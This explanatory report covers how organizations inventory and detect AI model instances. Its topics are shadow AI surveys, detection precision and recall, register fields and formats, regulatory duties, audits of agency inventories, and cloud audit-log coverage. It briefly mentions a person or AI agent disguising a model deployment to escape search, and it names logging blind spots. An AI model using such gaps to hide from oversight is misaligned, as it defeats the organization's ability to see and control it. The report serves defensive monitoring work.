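# How organizations inventory and detect every AI model instance running on their infrastructure

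## What has to be found, and why organizations lose track of it

An AI model inventory lists the AI models that an organization runs on its own machines or calls over the internet, with an owner and a location for each. Security teams want one because they can't patch, restrict or switch off a system they don't know about. Models are harder to list than servers. A model is a file of numbers until a program loads it, anyone with access can copy the file, and a program can use a model in another company's data center without storing any part of it.

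Those numbers are the weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, often in about half a byte, which shrinks the same model to four or five gigabytes with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on new examples so that it picks up a task or a style. Both complicate an inventory because the resulting file no longer matches the original, and a single download can turn into a dozen different files within a week.

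Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A laptop can run small models, but large ones need accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. An inference server is a program such as vLLM or Ollama that loads a model's weights and answers requests over a network port. Each loaded copy that can answer requests is one model instance. Many organizations use a hosted model interface instead of running models themselves. Their programs send text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and get the answer back, usually for a fee that depends on the amount of text. An agent is software in which a model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. It may use a hosted model or one the organization runs, and it may be a commercial coding assistant or a homemade script.

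### Three traces, and what happens when two go missing

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company wants to summarize claims without sending them outside the company. She downloads a five-gigabyte quantized version of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for download, to her work machine. The file is the first trace of the model, which isn't running yet, and it could sit there for years.

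Then she starts an inference server. A process reads the file, memory use rises by roughly the size of the weights, and the process listens on a port. A colleague connects a spreadsheet to that port, and the traffic of claims going in and summaries coming out is a third trace.

A search for only one of the three traces will miss some cases, because the traces don't always appear together. If she stops the server, the file stays. If she deletes the file on a Linux machine while the server is running, the process continues from memory. If she queries the model only from her own machine, the requests never reach the company network. If she sets the server to listen on a public address, strangers may be able to use it too.

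Now suppose she writes a thirty-line script that sends each claim to a hosted model. This leaves an ordinary script, a credential, an encrypted connection and a bill, which may go to her own credit card. There is no weights file, no process with gigabytes of weights in memory, and no work for the company's accelerators. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, explain why the usual tools do badly here. A network monitor records an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and the connection often goes to a content-delivery network that also carries traffic for unrelated services. The monitor does not cover laptops outside the corporate network. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss a short script, which has no installer.

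The destination of a request is also an unreliable clue. A program can reach a model through its developer, a cloud platform that resells it, an aggregator that offers hundreds of models behind one interface, or a relay at any web address. In most agents, a user can switch between these routes by changing one setting. Canale and Soulis use this setting for detection because it is stored on the machine, where a detector can read it.

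### Forgotten, unsanctioned, stolen, disguised

Models end up missing from the register, the organization's authoritative list, in four main ways. These ways differ in who is hiding what, which largely determines which searches will work.

A deployment can be forgotten without anyone trying to hide it. For example, a team sets up a model server for a three-month pilot, the pilot ends, the engineer changes jobs, and the server keeps running in a cloud account that another department pays for. No one is left to ask about the server, but a simple search ought to find it because its files have their usual names and it answers on its usual port.

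Unsanctioned deployments, in which staff use AI without the organization's approval or knowledge, are what people usually mean by shadow AI. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Gloucestershire Police in England dismissed a staff member who had used AI against the force's rules and had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Both cases involve outside services, but the analyst's private model server is also shadow AI if nobody approved it. People in this group mostly hide their AI use by not telling their managers, though some, as in the police case, also work around technical controls.

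A stolen model runs on weights that someone had no right to copy. An engineer might take a company's unreleased model from a restricted research cluster and load it on a machine in another department, or bring in a former employer's model and present it as new work. The thief has to hide where the weights came from but may run the model openly, even listing it in the register under a false name. After the server is found, someone still has to establish which model is on it.

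A disguised deployment is a model instance that a person or an AI agent has deliberately made to look like something else so that a search will miss it. For example, an administrator who sells model access on the side might run the model on company accelerators and pass it off as a scientific simulation. Names and labels are weak evidence when the person under suspicion chose them, so investigators have to rely more on evidence that is hard to fake, such as memory use and power draw.

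The kinds overlap. A stolen model may also be disguised, and many forgotten servers were probably never approved.

### How much goes unreported

Surveys cover the unsanctioned kind far better than the other three. Deloitte's UK firm questioned 25,000 workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026 and plans to repeat the survey every six months, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* (2026). It found that 63% had used generative AI for work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* that 31% said they used it without their employer's knowledge and 17% paid for at least one tool themselves. Yet only about one in ten had used a tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal. It is unclear whether the 31% refers to all workers or just to those who use AI. If it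 refers only to AI users, it amounts to about a fifth of those surveyed, which is still roughly double the share who admitted using a banned or disapproved tool. Much of the unreported use therefore seems to break no rule that the worker knows of.

An older and broader survey had similar results. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes a poll of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The school counts more than 32,000 of them as workers. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which gives the full results, reports that 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer. About 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 57% had concealed their use in some way, for example by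 presenting AI output as their own.

The same researchers found that conduct such as uploading company information to public tools was most common where employees reported a ban on generative AI: 67%, against 56% under a policy that guides its use and 33% where there was no policy. Some of that gap may exist because employees with no policy have fewer rules to break, and some organizations may have imposed bans because they already had a problem. Even so, neither a ban nor a supply of approved tools is evidence that there is no unapproved use to find. Deloitte (2025) found that 43% of workers who had generative AI available at work also used unapproved tools.

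The evidence for the United States is less direct. In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, 41% said their organization had integrated AI (Gallup, 2026), while half used AI in their own jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). Gallup attributed a similar gap in an earlier survey to some employees using personal tools or not knowing their employer's AI strategy (quoted in HR Dive). The nine-point gap therefore hints at unapproved use but does not measure it.

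Surveys that companies commission tend to give higher numbers. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports that 76% of 1,020 employees polled by the career site Resume Now had used AI tools they found themselves, and that the identity-security firm Okta puts the share using unapproved tools at 52%. The wording of the survey questions probably explains much of the gap between one in ten and three in four, since an employer may approve of a tool that a worker found alone.

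IBM's annual breach study covers organizations rather than individuals. The latest edition, with research by the Ponemon Institute, is based on 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% of the sample had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier, and that 68% had no finished AI policy. The 43% and 20% may not be comparable, because Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the first as a share of security incidents, whereas the second was a share of organizations. ComplexDiscovery adds that the 602 organizations are not a statistical sample, that Ponemon draws a different set each year, that the governance answers are self-reported, and that IBM sells products of the kind the findings favor.

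Only 29% of organizations in the 2026 study regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. The previous year's figure was 34%, but that was a share of organizations that already had an AI policy (IBM, 2025). If the 29% is also a share of that group, fewer than one in ten breached organizations run regular audits.

Agents are likely to widen the gap. They write scripts, install packages and schedule jobs with the privileges of whoever started them, and any of these may itself call a model. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved software grows exponentially once such scripts, packages and jobs multiply faster than the organization retires them, though their argument rests on a model with stated assumptions, not on measurement. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that each agent also needs an identity to log in to other systems, that these identities are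 hard to inventory, and that fewer than half of the organizations studied were actively securing them. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture."

These surveys count people, tools and incidents rather than model instances, and there is no sound way to convert those counts into a number of instances. Five thousand hospital staff may share a single instance, while one developer may run four on a laptop. A thousand employees with secret chatbot accounts add outside calls but no instances on the company's machines. The closest figure to a machine count comes from a vendor that Canale and Soulis cite. In nearly 10,000 developer environments, 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to tools. But an MCP server is not a model, so even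 this figure is little help in estimating how many instances are running. The vendor also estimates that security programs detect about a third of their organization's AI.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

An organization that starts searching needs a way to tell how good the search is. Take an invented company with 2,000 machines, 40 of which run a model, and a scanner that raises 50 alarms:

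| | Runs a model | Runs no model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 30 | 20 |
| Scanner stays silent | 10 | 1,940 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of machines without a real case that set off an alarm, here 20 of 1,960, or about 1%.

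Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, two in five of the scanner's alarms are wrong, because machines without a model vastly outnumber those running one. The share of false alarms grows as the target becomes rarer. If only four machines ran a model, the same scanner would find three of them and still raise about 20 false alarms, so precision would drop to 13%. Disguised deployments are presumably rare, so anyone searching for them should expect to spend most of their time checking machines that have none.

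Recall is harder to measure than precision. The company can work out precision by investigating its 50 alarms, but it doesn't know about the ten machines the scanner missed. An overall recall figure can also mislead, because a scanner that found all 30 forgotten servers and none of ten disguised ones would score 75%.

Testers get around the first problem by planting known cases. Canale and Soulis set up 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads on one workstation, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules that looked only at behavior, such as whether a program holds a remote connection and also runs commands, raised a false alarm on every "behavioural twin", their term for the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. Their own detector, which also tries to identify the remote service, flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most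 runs. For an agent that worked only intermittently, about one scan in three succeeded. If scans were independent, three of them would find such an agent about 70% of the time, so recall depends on scan frequency as well as on the tool. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their test is too small to rank detectors.

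## Setting up the register: what counts as one entry and who must keep one

An organization needs a register before it starts searching, because a search result means little until someone compares it with a list of what should be there. The register's designers first have to decide what one entry stands for, since the same systems can produce quite different totals depending on that choice.

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example decides to run a model officially. It downloads one open-weight model and fine-tunes it twice, once to summarize claims and once to draft letters to customers. One server runs the original model, which sorts incoming mail. Two more run the claims version, and another two run the letters version. The company also pays for an outside service that translates foreign claims. Three of the company's programs call it, each with its own key.

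| Unit | What the company counts | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Use case | Handling claims; corresponding with customers | 2 |
| Model | The open-weight model; the outside model | 2 |
| Version | The original, its two fine-tuned versions, the outside model | 4 |
| Instance | One loaded copy on each of five servers | 5 |
| Credential | Keys to the outside service | 3 |

Which total matters depends on the situation. If researchers find a flaw in the open-weight model, the company needs the list of versions, because both fine-tuned ones have probably inherited the flaw. To switch off the claims version, it needs the list of instances. If a key leaks, it needs the list of credentials. A regulator who wants to know how AI affects customers will ask about use cases.

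Use cases are the hardest to count consistently because people disagree about where one ends. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, disagreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about two entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that the IRS built to pick tax returns for research audits and that two other business units now use to pick returns for enforcement. The IRS listed these uses as one use case because their goals were similar. It also listed a program that translates computer code and a chatbot that explains code as one use case. GAO thought the two entries should have been five. Under the IRS's definition, a use case may contain several models, so its total can't be converted into a number of models, let alone instances.

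Instances have a clear boundary but may not last long. Many cloud platforms start extra copies of a model when demand rises and stop them when it falls, so a list of instances may be out of date within an hour. A sensible compromise is to make the version the main entry and link it to the use cases it serves, the places where it may run and the credentials that give access to it. Where copies start and stop automatically, the register can record the rule that starts them and the maximum number it may start.

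### One entry, field by field

A usable entry has nine fields. It needs a permanent identifier, the parent model, the host, an owner who will answer questions, the purpose, and the approval with its expiry date. It also needs a file hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies exact copies but not altered ones. "Data reached" lists the databases and documents the model's programs can read, which largely determines how much harm a mistake could do. "Last seen" is the date a search last found the model running. Nobody should fill it in by hand, because it is useful only as evidence independent of the owner.

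Companies could keep all this in a spreadsheet or in one of two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, that let tools exchange it. Both began as formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components that customers can use to check for faulty ones. CycloneDX now also covers machine-learning models, and a file that describes them is often called an ML-BOM. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). Version 3.0.1 of SPDX (2024) covers AI models and datasets and has a set of fields for them called the AI profile.

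Here is the insurer's entry for its claims version, with the place each format has for it:

| Field | Entry | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MODEL-0042, version 3 | `bom-ref`, `name`, `version` | `spdxId`, `name`, `packageVersion` |
| File hash | SHA-256, 9f2c…e71b | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Parent model | MODEL-0017, the original open-weight model | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | a `descendantOf` relationship |
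| Host | claims-gpu-1 and claims-gpu-2 | custom property | annotation |
| Owner | Head of claims operations | custom property | annotation |
| Purpose | Summarizes claims for adjusters; decides no payments | `modelCard`, under `useCases` | `informationAboutApplication` |
| Data reached | Claims database, including medical reports | custom property | a yes-or-no field for sensitive personal information, plus annotation |
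| Approval | AI review board, 12 March 2026, for one year | custom property | annotation |
| Last seen | 4 December 2026, two instances | custom property | annotation |

A model card is a structured description of what a model does and where it fails. CycloneDX allows one only on a component whose type is "machine-learning-model", according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for handling CycloneDX files. A tool that lists the model as an ordinary file therefore has no place to record the model's purpose.

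The formats describe the model itself well, but they are poor at recording where it runs and who is responsible for it, because they were designed for suppliers, who can't know which machine a customer will put a component on. Both formats have fields for a component's maker, but these don't fit the insurer's head of claims, who is responsible for the model but didn't make it. A company can record the missing details in custom properties, but another company's software can't interpret them unless the two companies agree on names.

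Passing a format check is also weak evidence that an entry is complete. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires the format name and version number at the top level of a file, but the serial number is optional. SPDX's *AI* requires every AI package to have a license statement, but ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that the fields for model type, limitations and energy use are optional. An organization therefore has to set its own minimum set of required fields, which should include the hash, host and owner.

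Software can fill in part of an entry. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, which documents a commercial product, describes automatically collecting a model's origin, license and architecture and exporting them in either format. This works for models already in the product's catalog, which are the least likely to be missing from a register.

### Who has to keep an inventory, and of what

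Five sets of rules and standards come up most often when organizations plan an inventory. None of them requires a list of running instances.

| Source | Unit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI system | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI system | Voluntary, with certification |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI system | Law, mainly for providers |
| US federal inventories | Use case | Law, for most agencies |
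| US bank guidance | Quantitative model, excluding generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable |

The 2023 framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organizations have a mechanism for inventorying AI systems and give it resources that match their own risk priorities. A company could follow that advice and still spend very little on finding systems it considers harmless.

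ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring structured inventories of AI systems. A control in its annex also covers documenting the computing resources a system uses. That could well produce a list of servers, but the control doesn't require a list of the copies running on them.

The EU AI Act has no general duty to inventory AI, but it requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to register systems from a list of high-risk uses in a public database. A provider that judges its own listed system not to be high-risk must register it too. The European Commission tried and failed to drop that second duty, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amending law, Regulation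 (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later and shortened the registration form for these self-assessed systems. Most of the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026).

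Pricing life or health insurance for individuals is on the high-risk list. An insurer that built an AI system for this would register it once, whether it ran on one server or five hundred.

US federal agencies have the most detailed duty. The law requires them to inventory their AI use cases every year, following instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers projects in development, pilots, working systems and recently retired ones, whether an agency built or bought them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory, and most research is exempt. An agency may report any of 20 common uses of commercial AI once, however many offices have it, unless the use is high-impact. Code generation is one of the 20, so a department with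 three thousand coding assistants can report them as one entry.

OMB's form has 32 possible fields, including the purpose, the vendor, the use of personal data and the name of any system with a security authorization, which is the closest the form comes to recording a location. It has no field for a host, a file hash or the number of instances. Agencies must list a retired use case in one more inventory and may then drop it. That is reasonable for public reporting, but an internal register should keep retired entries permanently to help staff find forgotten servers.

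Banks kept model inventories long before chatbots. US guidance from 2011 said they should list models in use, in development and recently retired. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026 and calls an inventory "common industry practice". It mentions models in development or in use, but not retired ones, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope, so for now a bank can follow the guidance closely and have no language model in its inventory, though the regulators still expect banks to govern such tools through their own risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the regulators planned to ask for information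 about how banks use AI.

### What auditors found in declared inventories

This kind of inventory depends on people reporting their own systems. Government auditors have checked several, and the audit of the IRS inventory is the most detailed. The IRS listed 126 active use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, which is about half of the active use cases if all 62 were active. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.

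Many entries were also late. Work on 43 use cases began before the first public inventory in August 2022, but they did not reach the internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022, the IRS began building a tool to spot insider threats among users of its systems, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. Changing federal definitions caused some of the delay. For example, simple regression models had to be in the 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one.

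Missing entries are more serious than blank fields. The IRS had left out of its inventory AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather information online. Officials told GAO that they knew about the inventory process but not that it applied to AI under contract. The investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement, and they later planned to submit seven more use cases. GAO found these gaps by reading documents and interviewing officials, without scanning any machines. It would have missed any AI that nobody had documented or remembered, so its list is a minimum.

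The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. It decided to accept entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. That was the right choice for detection, because a search needs an entry to match each system against, and details such as the benefit statement can be added later.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies, did worse. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found that it had not reported consistently. According to Hansen's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026), the agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, partly because officials believed they had no AI that qualified, although they had at least one such system. Officials also blamed poor documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. The SBA published a list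 of seven use cases in March 2026. Six months later, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), its inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans and advised the agency to collect all its use cases at least once a year.

GAO had earlier checked the 2022 inventories of 20 agencies and found comprehensive information in only five. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies for 2025, up from 2,133 at 41 agencies a year before. That is an increase of about 70%, although the article describes it as more than a doubling. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, along with an unusually large jump at NASA.

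Even a single year's total can change. FedScoop reported that the 2024 list grew from about 1,700 uses to 2,133 after an update. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. The omission alone doesn't show whether the FBI stopped using the service or stopped listing it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI systems for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organizations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, only 5% of which were in the public Algorithm Register. Organizations did not have to register every system, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, so the other 95% were not all violations. The auditors also saw an incentive for organizations to classify their systems as low risk. Both the survey count and the register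 rely on what organizations declare.

The audits mostly caught honest mistakes by people who had misread the rules, changed jobs or not thought of a contractor's product as their own AI. Self-declaration can reveal a forgotten or unsanctioned deployment if someone asks the right person, but it won't reveal a stolen or disguised one, because the only person who knows about it has a reason to leave it out.

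### Reconciling the register with what a search finds

Reconciliation means matching the declared entries against the results of a search and explaining every difference. This requires an identifier that appears in both the entries and the results. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI discovery* (2026) documents a product that adds discovered AI to a company's equipment database and relies on the identifiers that each cloud platform assigns, such as Amazon's resource names. On a company's own machines, the host name, port and file hash can serve as identifiers. Names that people type in are unreliable, since "claims-summary" and "Claims Summarizer v3" may well be the same thing.

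Suppose the insurer's register lists its five instances and a scan finds six. Four appear in both, one appears only in the register, and two appear only in the scan.

For the four matches, the team updates the "last seen" date and compares the other fields. If the hash has changed, an engineer may have installed a new version without telling anyone, or someone may have swapped the model. The listed owner may also have left the company. If an entry is marked as retired but its server is still answering requests, it is a forgotten deployment, which is easy to deal with because the old entry includes the name of someone to ask.

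If a scan misses a registered instance, the instance may have stopped or moved, so the team should ask its owner before changing the entry. If it is running normally, the scan has failed on a known case and has probably missed unknown ones like it. The register therefore doubles as a test of the scan, provided nobody deletes entries just because the scan didn't find them.

Each of the two undeclared instances gets a provisional entry with the status "unapproved". The team then looks for an owner through the account that started the process, the department that pays for the machine and the people who log in to it. One instance has the same hash as the claims version and is on a test machine, where an engineer left it in the spring. He can register it or shut it down. If nobody had claimed it, it would have been safer to cut off its network access for a few weeks before deleting it, in case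 another program depended on it.

The other instance has a hash that matches nothing. If an employee set it up to get work done, it is usually best to treat it as a late request for approval, since people who expect punishment will hide the next one better. If there are signs of theft or disguise, the team should copy the disk and memory and bring in the security and legal staff before questioning the owner, because a warned owner can delete the evidence in seconds.

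Bandara and colleagues propose automating much of this. Many developers send a record of each model call to a monitoring service so that they can find errors and track costs. The proposed system reads those records and registers any AI system it doesn't recognize. They argue that such records are more complete and current than any register people maintain by hand. That is plausible for applications whose developers have connected a monitoring service. The system would miss the private server on the analyst's work machine and anything a thief runs, because neither would be connected to such a service.

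Automatic registration can also hide a stolen model. If discovery alone puts a model on the authoritative list, the first scan that finds the stolen model will register it, and later scans will report a match. An automatic process can safely create the provisional entry, but someone other than the model's owner should have to approve it.

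## Reading cloud accounts and audit logs

Cloud providers record every machine and model service a customer rents, because they bill for them. They also keep audit logs of who called which of their interfaces and when. An organization can search both without installing anything on its own machines, so the cloud is usually the easiest place to start.

### Listing accounts, services and machines

The search begins with a list of accounts, because a team can't search an account it doesn't know about. Amazon's cloud (AWS) divides a customer's resources into accounts, Microsoft Azure into subscriptions, and Google Cloud into projects. Most resources also belong to a region, a group of data centers in one part of the world. In AWS's default log viewer, each search covers one account and one region, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. An insurer with 20 accounts and 15 regions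 would have to run 300 searches, so it should first set up a log that combines events from all its accounts and regions.

The provider's list shows only accounts that have joined the organization. If a team opened its own account with a company card, the finance department can find it by searching card statements and expense claims for the providers' names.

Managed model services, where the cloud provider runs the machines, can list the models, endpoints and agents that a customer has set up. They include Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, Amazon SageMaker, which can host a customer's own models, Microsoft Foundry on Azure, and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, however, the list may be empty even while programs are calling models. AWS removed the switch for model access in 2025 and left every model enabled by default, according to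 InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026).

The third list covers rented machines with accelerators, which an organization can identify by machine type. AWS's p4d.24xlarge, for example, has eight GPUs. The list should include stopped machines, because their disks may still hold model weights. It won't include small models that run on ordinary processors.

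These lists show what exists today, while a log shows what happened during the period it covers. A server that started two years ago and is still running is on the list, but the log entry for its creation may be gone. Only the log shows a server that ran for one weekend in October.

### What the providers record

All three providers record administrative events, such as creating a machine or deploying a model, by default. Only AWS records individual model calls by default, and it records only some of them. No provider keeps the text of prompts and answers for the customer unless the customer asks.

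| Provider and record | By default | How to switch it on | Not recorded | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: administrative events | On | Not needed | Activity inside a machine | 90 days |
| AWS: model calls | On for ordinary calls through `bedrock-runtime`; off for `bedrock-mantle` and for agents | Data events, at extra cost | Prompts and answers | 90 days for default records; otherwise the customer decides |
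| AWS: prompts and answers | Off | Invocation logging, in each account and region | Calls through `bedrock-mantle` | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
| Azure: administrative events | On | Not needed | Most read operations; activity inside a machine | 90 days |
| Azure: model calls | Off | A diagnostic setting on each resource | Prompts and answers; the caller's identity if it used an API key | Customer decides |
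| Azure: prompts and answers | Off | A gateway with message logging | Calls that bypass the gateway | Customer decides |
| Google: administrative events | Always on | Not needed | Activity inside a machine | 400 days |
| Google: model calls | Off | Data Access audit logs | Prompts and answers; all calls with express-mode keys | 30 days, unless the customer changes it |
| Google: prompts and answers | Off | Request-response logging | The caller's identity and address; calls outside the sample | Customer decides |

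Programs can reach Amazon Bedrock models through two web addresses. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the CloudTrail audit log includes ordinary model calls through the older address, `bedrock-runtime`, by default, but not calls to Bedrock agents or some less common kinds of model call. On the newer address, `bedrock-mantle`, model calls are "data events", which customers must turn on and pay for, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. If a developer moved a program to the newer address, its calls would drop out of the default log. Even with data events on, searches and alerts that filter for the old service name would miss them.

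Prompt logging has the same hole. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it doesn't cover `bedrock-mantle` at all.

On Azure, the setting that logs model calls applies to one resource at a time, so it is easy to miss one. Microsoft automatically counts requests and tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) for each deployed model, but these totals don't identify the callers. Azure's built-in logs leave out prompts and answers, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*. To record them, an organization can route its calls through Azure's API Management gateway and turn on message logging there, according to Microsoft's documentation.

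Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists uploading a model and deploying it to an endpoint among the events that customers can't stop the administrative log from recording. Google Cloud keeps these records for 400 days. But calls made with express-mode keys leave no audit log that the customer can read, according to *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Customers can't change this with a setting, so someone has to find such keys another way, for instance by searching programs' configuration files.

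Short log retention causes the most trouble when an organization is looking for forgotten deployments. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* describes that log as the only place that records who created a resource, and Azure deletes its entries after 90 days. If a team set up a server in January and nobody exported the log, the easiest way to find the server's owner is gone by summer. An organization should therefore start exporting its logs before it does anything else.

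Prompt text matters less for an inventory because the call record already includes the model and usually the caller. Logging the insurer's prompts would also create a second copy of medical reports to protect. Prompt logging makes more sense for a particular investigation than for every account.

### From a logged call to a register entry

Suppose the insurer has turned on data events for `bedrock-mantle` and collected 18,000 model calls in a month. An analyst groups them by account, caller and model, which leaves 11 combinations. Ten match entries in the register. The eleventh made 640 calls, and one of its records, shortened here, has the same fields as a sample that AWS publishes:

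```
eventTime         2026-11-30 14:32:11 UTC
eventName         CreateInference
awsRegion         us-east-1
account           claims-test
userName          letters-trial
userAgent         OpenAI/Python 1.50.0
model             anthropic.claude-opus-4-7
metadata          team = platform
project           proj_abc123
```

The model field identifies Claude Opus 4.7, made by Anthropic. The user agent identifies only the software library that sent the request, which is OpenAI's, so a search for OpenAI's name would have led the analyst to the wrong supplier.

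"letters-trial" is an account for a program, not a person. The team tag points to the platform team, but whoever writes the program chooses the tag, and the platform team has never heard of this one. The analyst therefore turns to the administrative events and finds that an engineer in customer correspondence created the project in October. The engineer confirms that the program is hers and that she had copied the tag along with some sample code. The analyst can now fill in the nine fields:

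| Register field | Entry | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MODEL-0058, provisional | The register |
| File hash | None, because the company has no copy of the weights | Not applicable |
| Parent model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Call record |
| Host | Bedrock, us-east-1, claims-test account, proj_abc123 | Call record |
| Owner | Engineer in customer correspondence | Administrative event, then the engineer |
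| Purpose | Drafts replies to complaints | The engineer |
| Data reached | Complaint letters | The engineer |
| Approval | Unapproved | No approval on file |
| Last seen | 30 November 2026 | Call record |

The log contained the technical fields but not the purpose, and the engineer might be wrong about the data. The analyst can check the engineer's answer against the program's cloud permissions, which may well include databases that the engineer doesn't know it can read.

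Duplicate events on `bedrock-runtime` can inflate a count of calls, though not a count of callers. When a model streams its answer, CloudTrail records one event for the call and another, with the token counts, when the answer is complete. A customer who also records Bedrock data events gets a copy of each, so a thousand streamed calls can produce four thousand events. AWS advises counting only `AwsApiCall` events, but customers who record data events as well still have to remove the copies.

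### Matching callers to owners

The engineer was easy to find because AWS had recorded a named user. Programs are harder to trace when they share a gateway that calls the model under its own name. The cloud log then shows only the gateway, so the analyst needs the gateway's records to tell the programs apart.

API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has the string can use it. On Google Cloud, a standard key belongs to a single service account, so the log attributes every call to that account, however many people share the key. Programs that log in with their own identity appear in the log under their own names.

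Azure's records contain even less detail. *Artificial authentication*, Graeber's guide to investigating misuse of Azure's OpenAI service, includes a call record from October 2024. The record lists the model, its version and the deployment name, but the last part of the caller's IP address is masked. The identity field is filled in only when the caller logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and is empty when the caller uses an API key.

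Graeber suggests two ways around this. Azure's activity log records each time someone displays a resource's keys, which gives the analyst a short list of people to ask. An organization can also store its keys in a vault that logs every read, and investigate any model call without a matching read in the previous two minutes. The second method suits programs that fetch the key for every request, because a program that fetches it once at startup and runs all day would cause constant false alarms.

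Giving each program its own identity is better than using shared keys. Any call without an identity is then worth investigating.

### Rented GPU machines

The largest gap concerns models that an organization runs itself on rented machines. Suppose an engineer rents a GPU machine on AWS, logs in, downloads a model and starts an inference server. CloudTrail records the rental as a `RunInstances` event. An example from the training company KodeKloud includes the disk image, the machine's configuration and its network settings. CloudTrail does not record the download, the server starting or a later switch to another model, because these happen inside the machine.

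Azure's activity log has the same blind spot. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* describes the log as tracking each resource "as seen from outside that resource", such as when a virtual machine is started. By contrast, uploading the same model to Google's managed platform creates one administrative event, and deploying it creates another.

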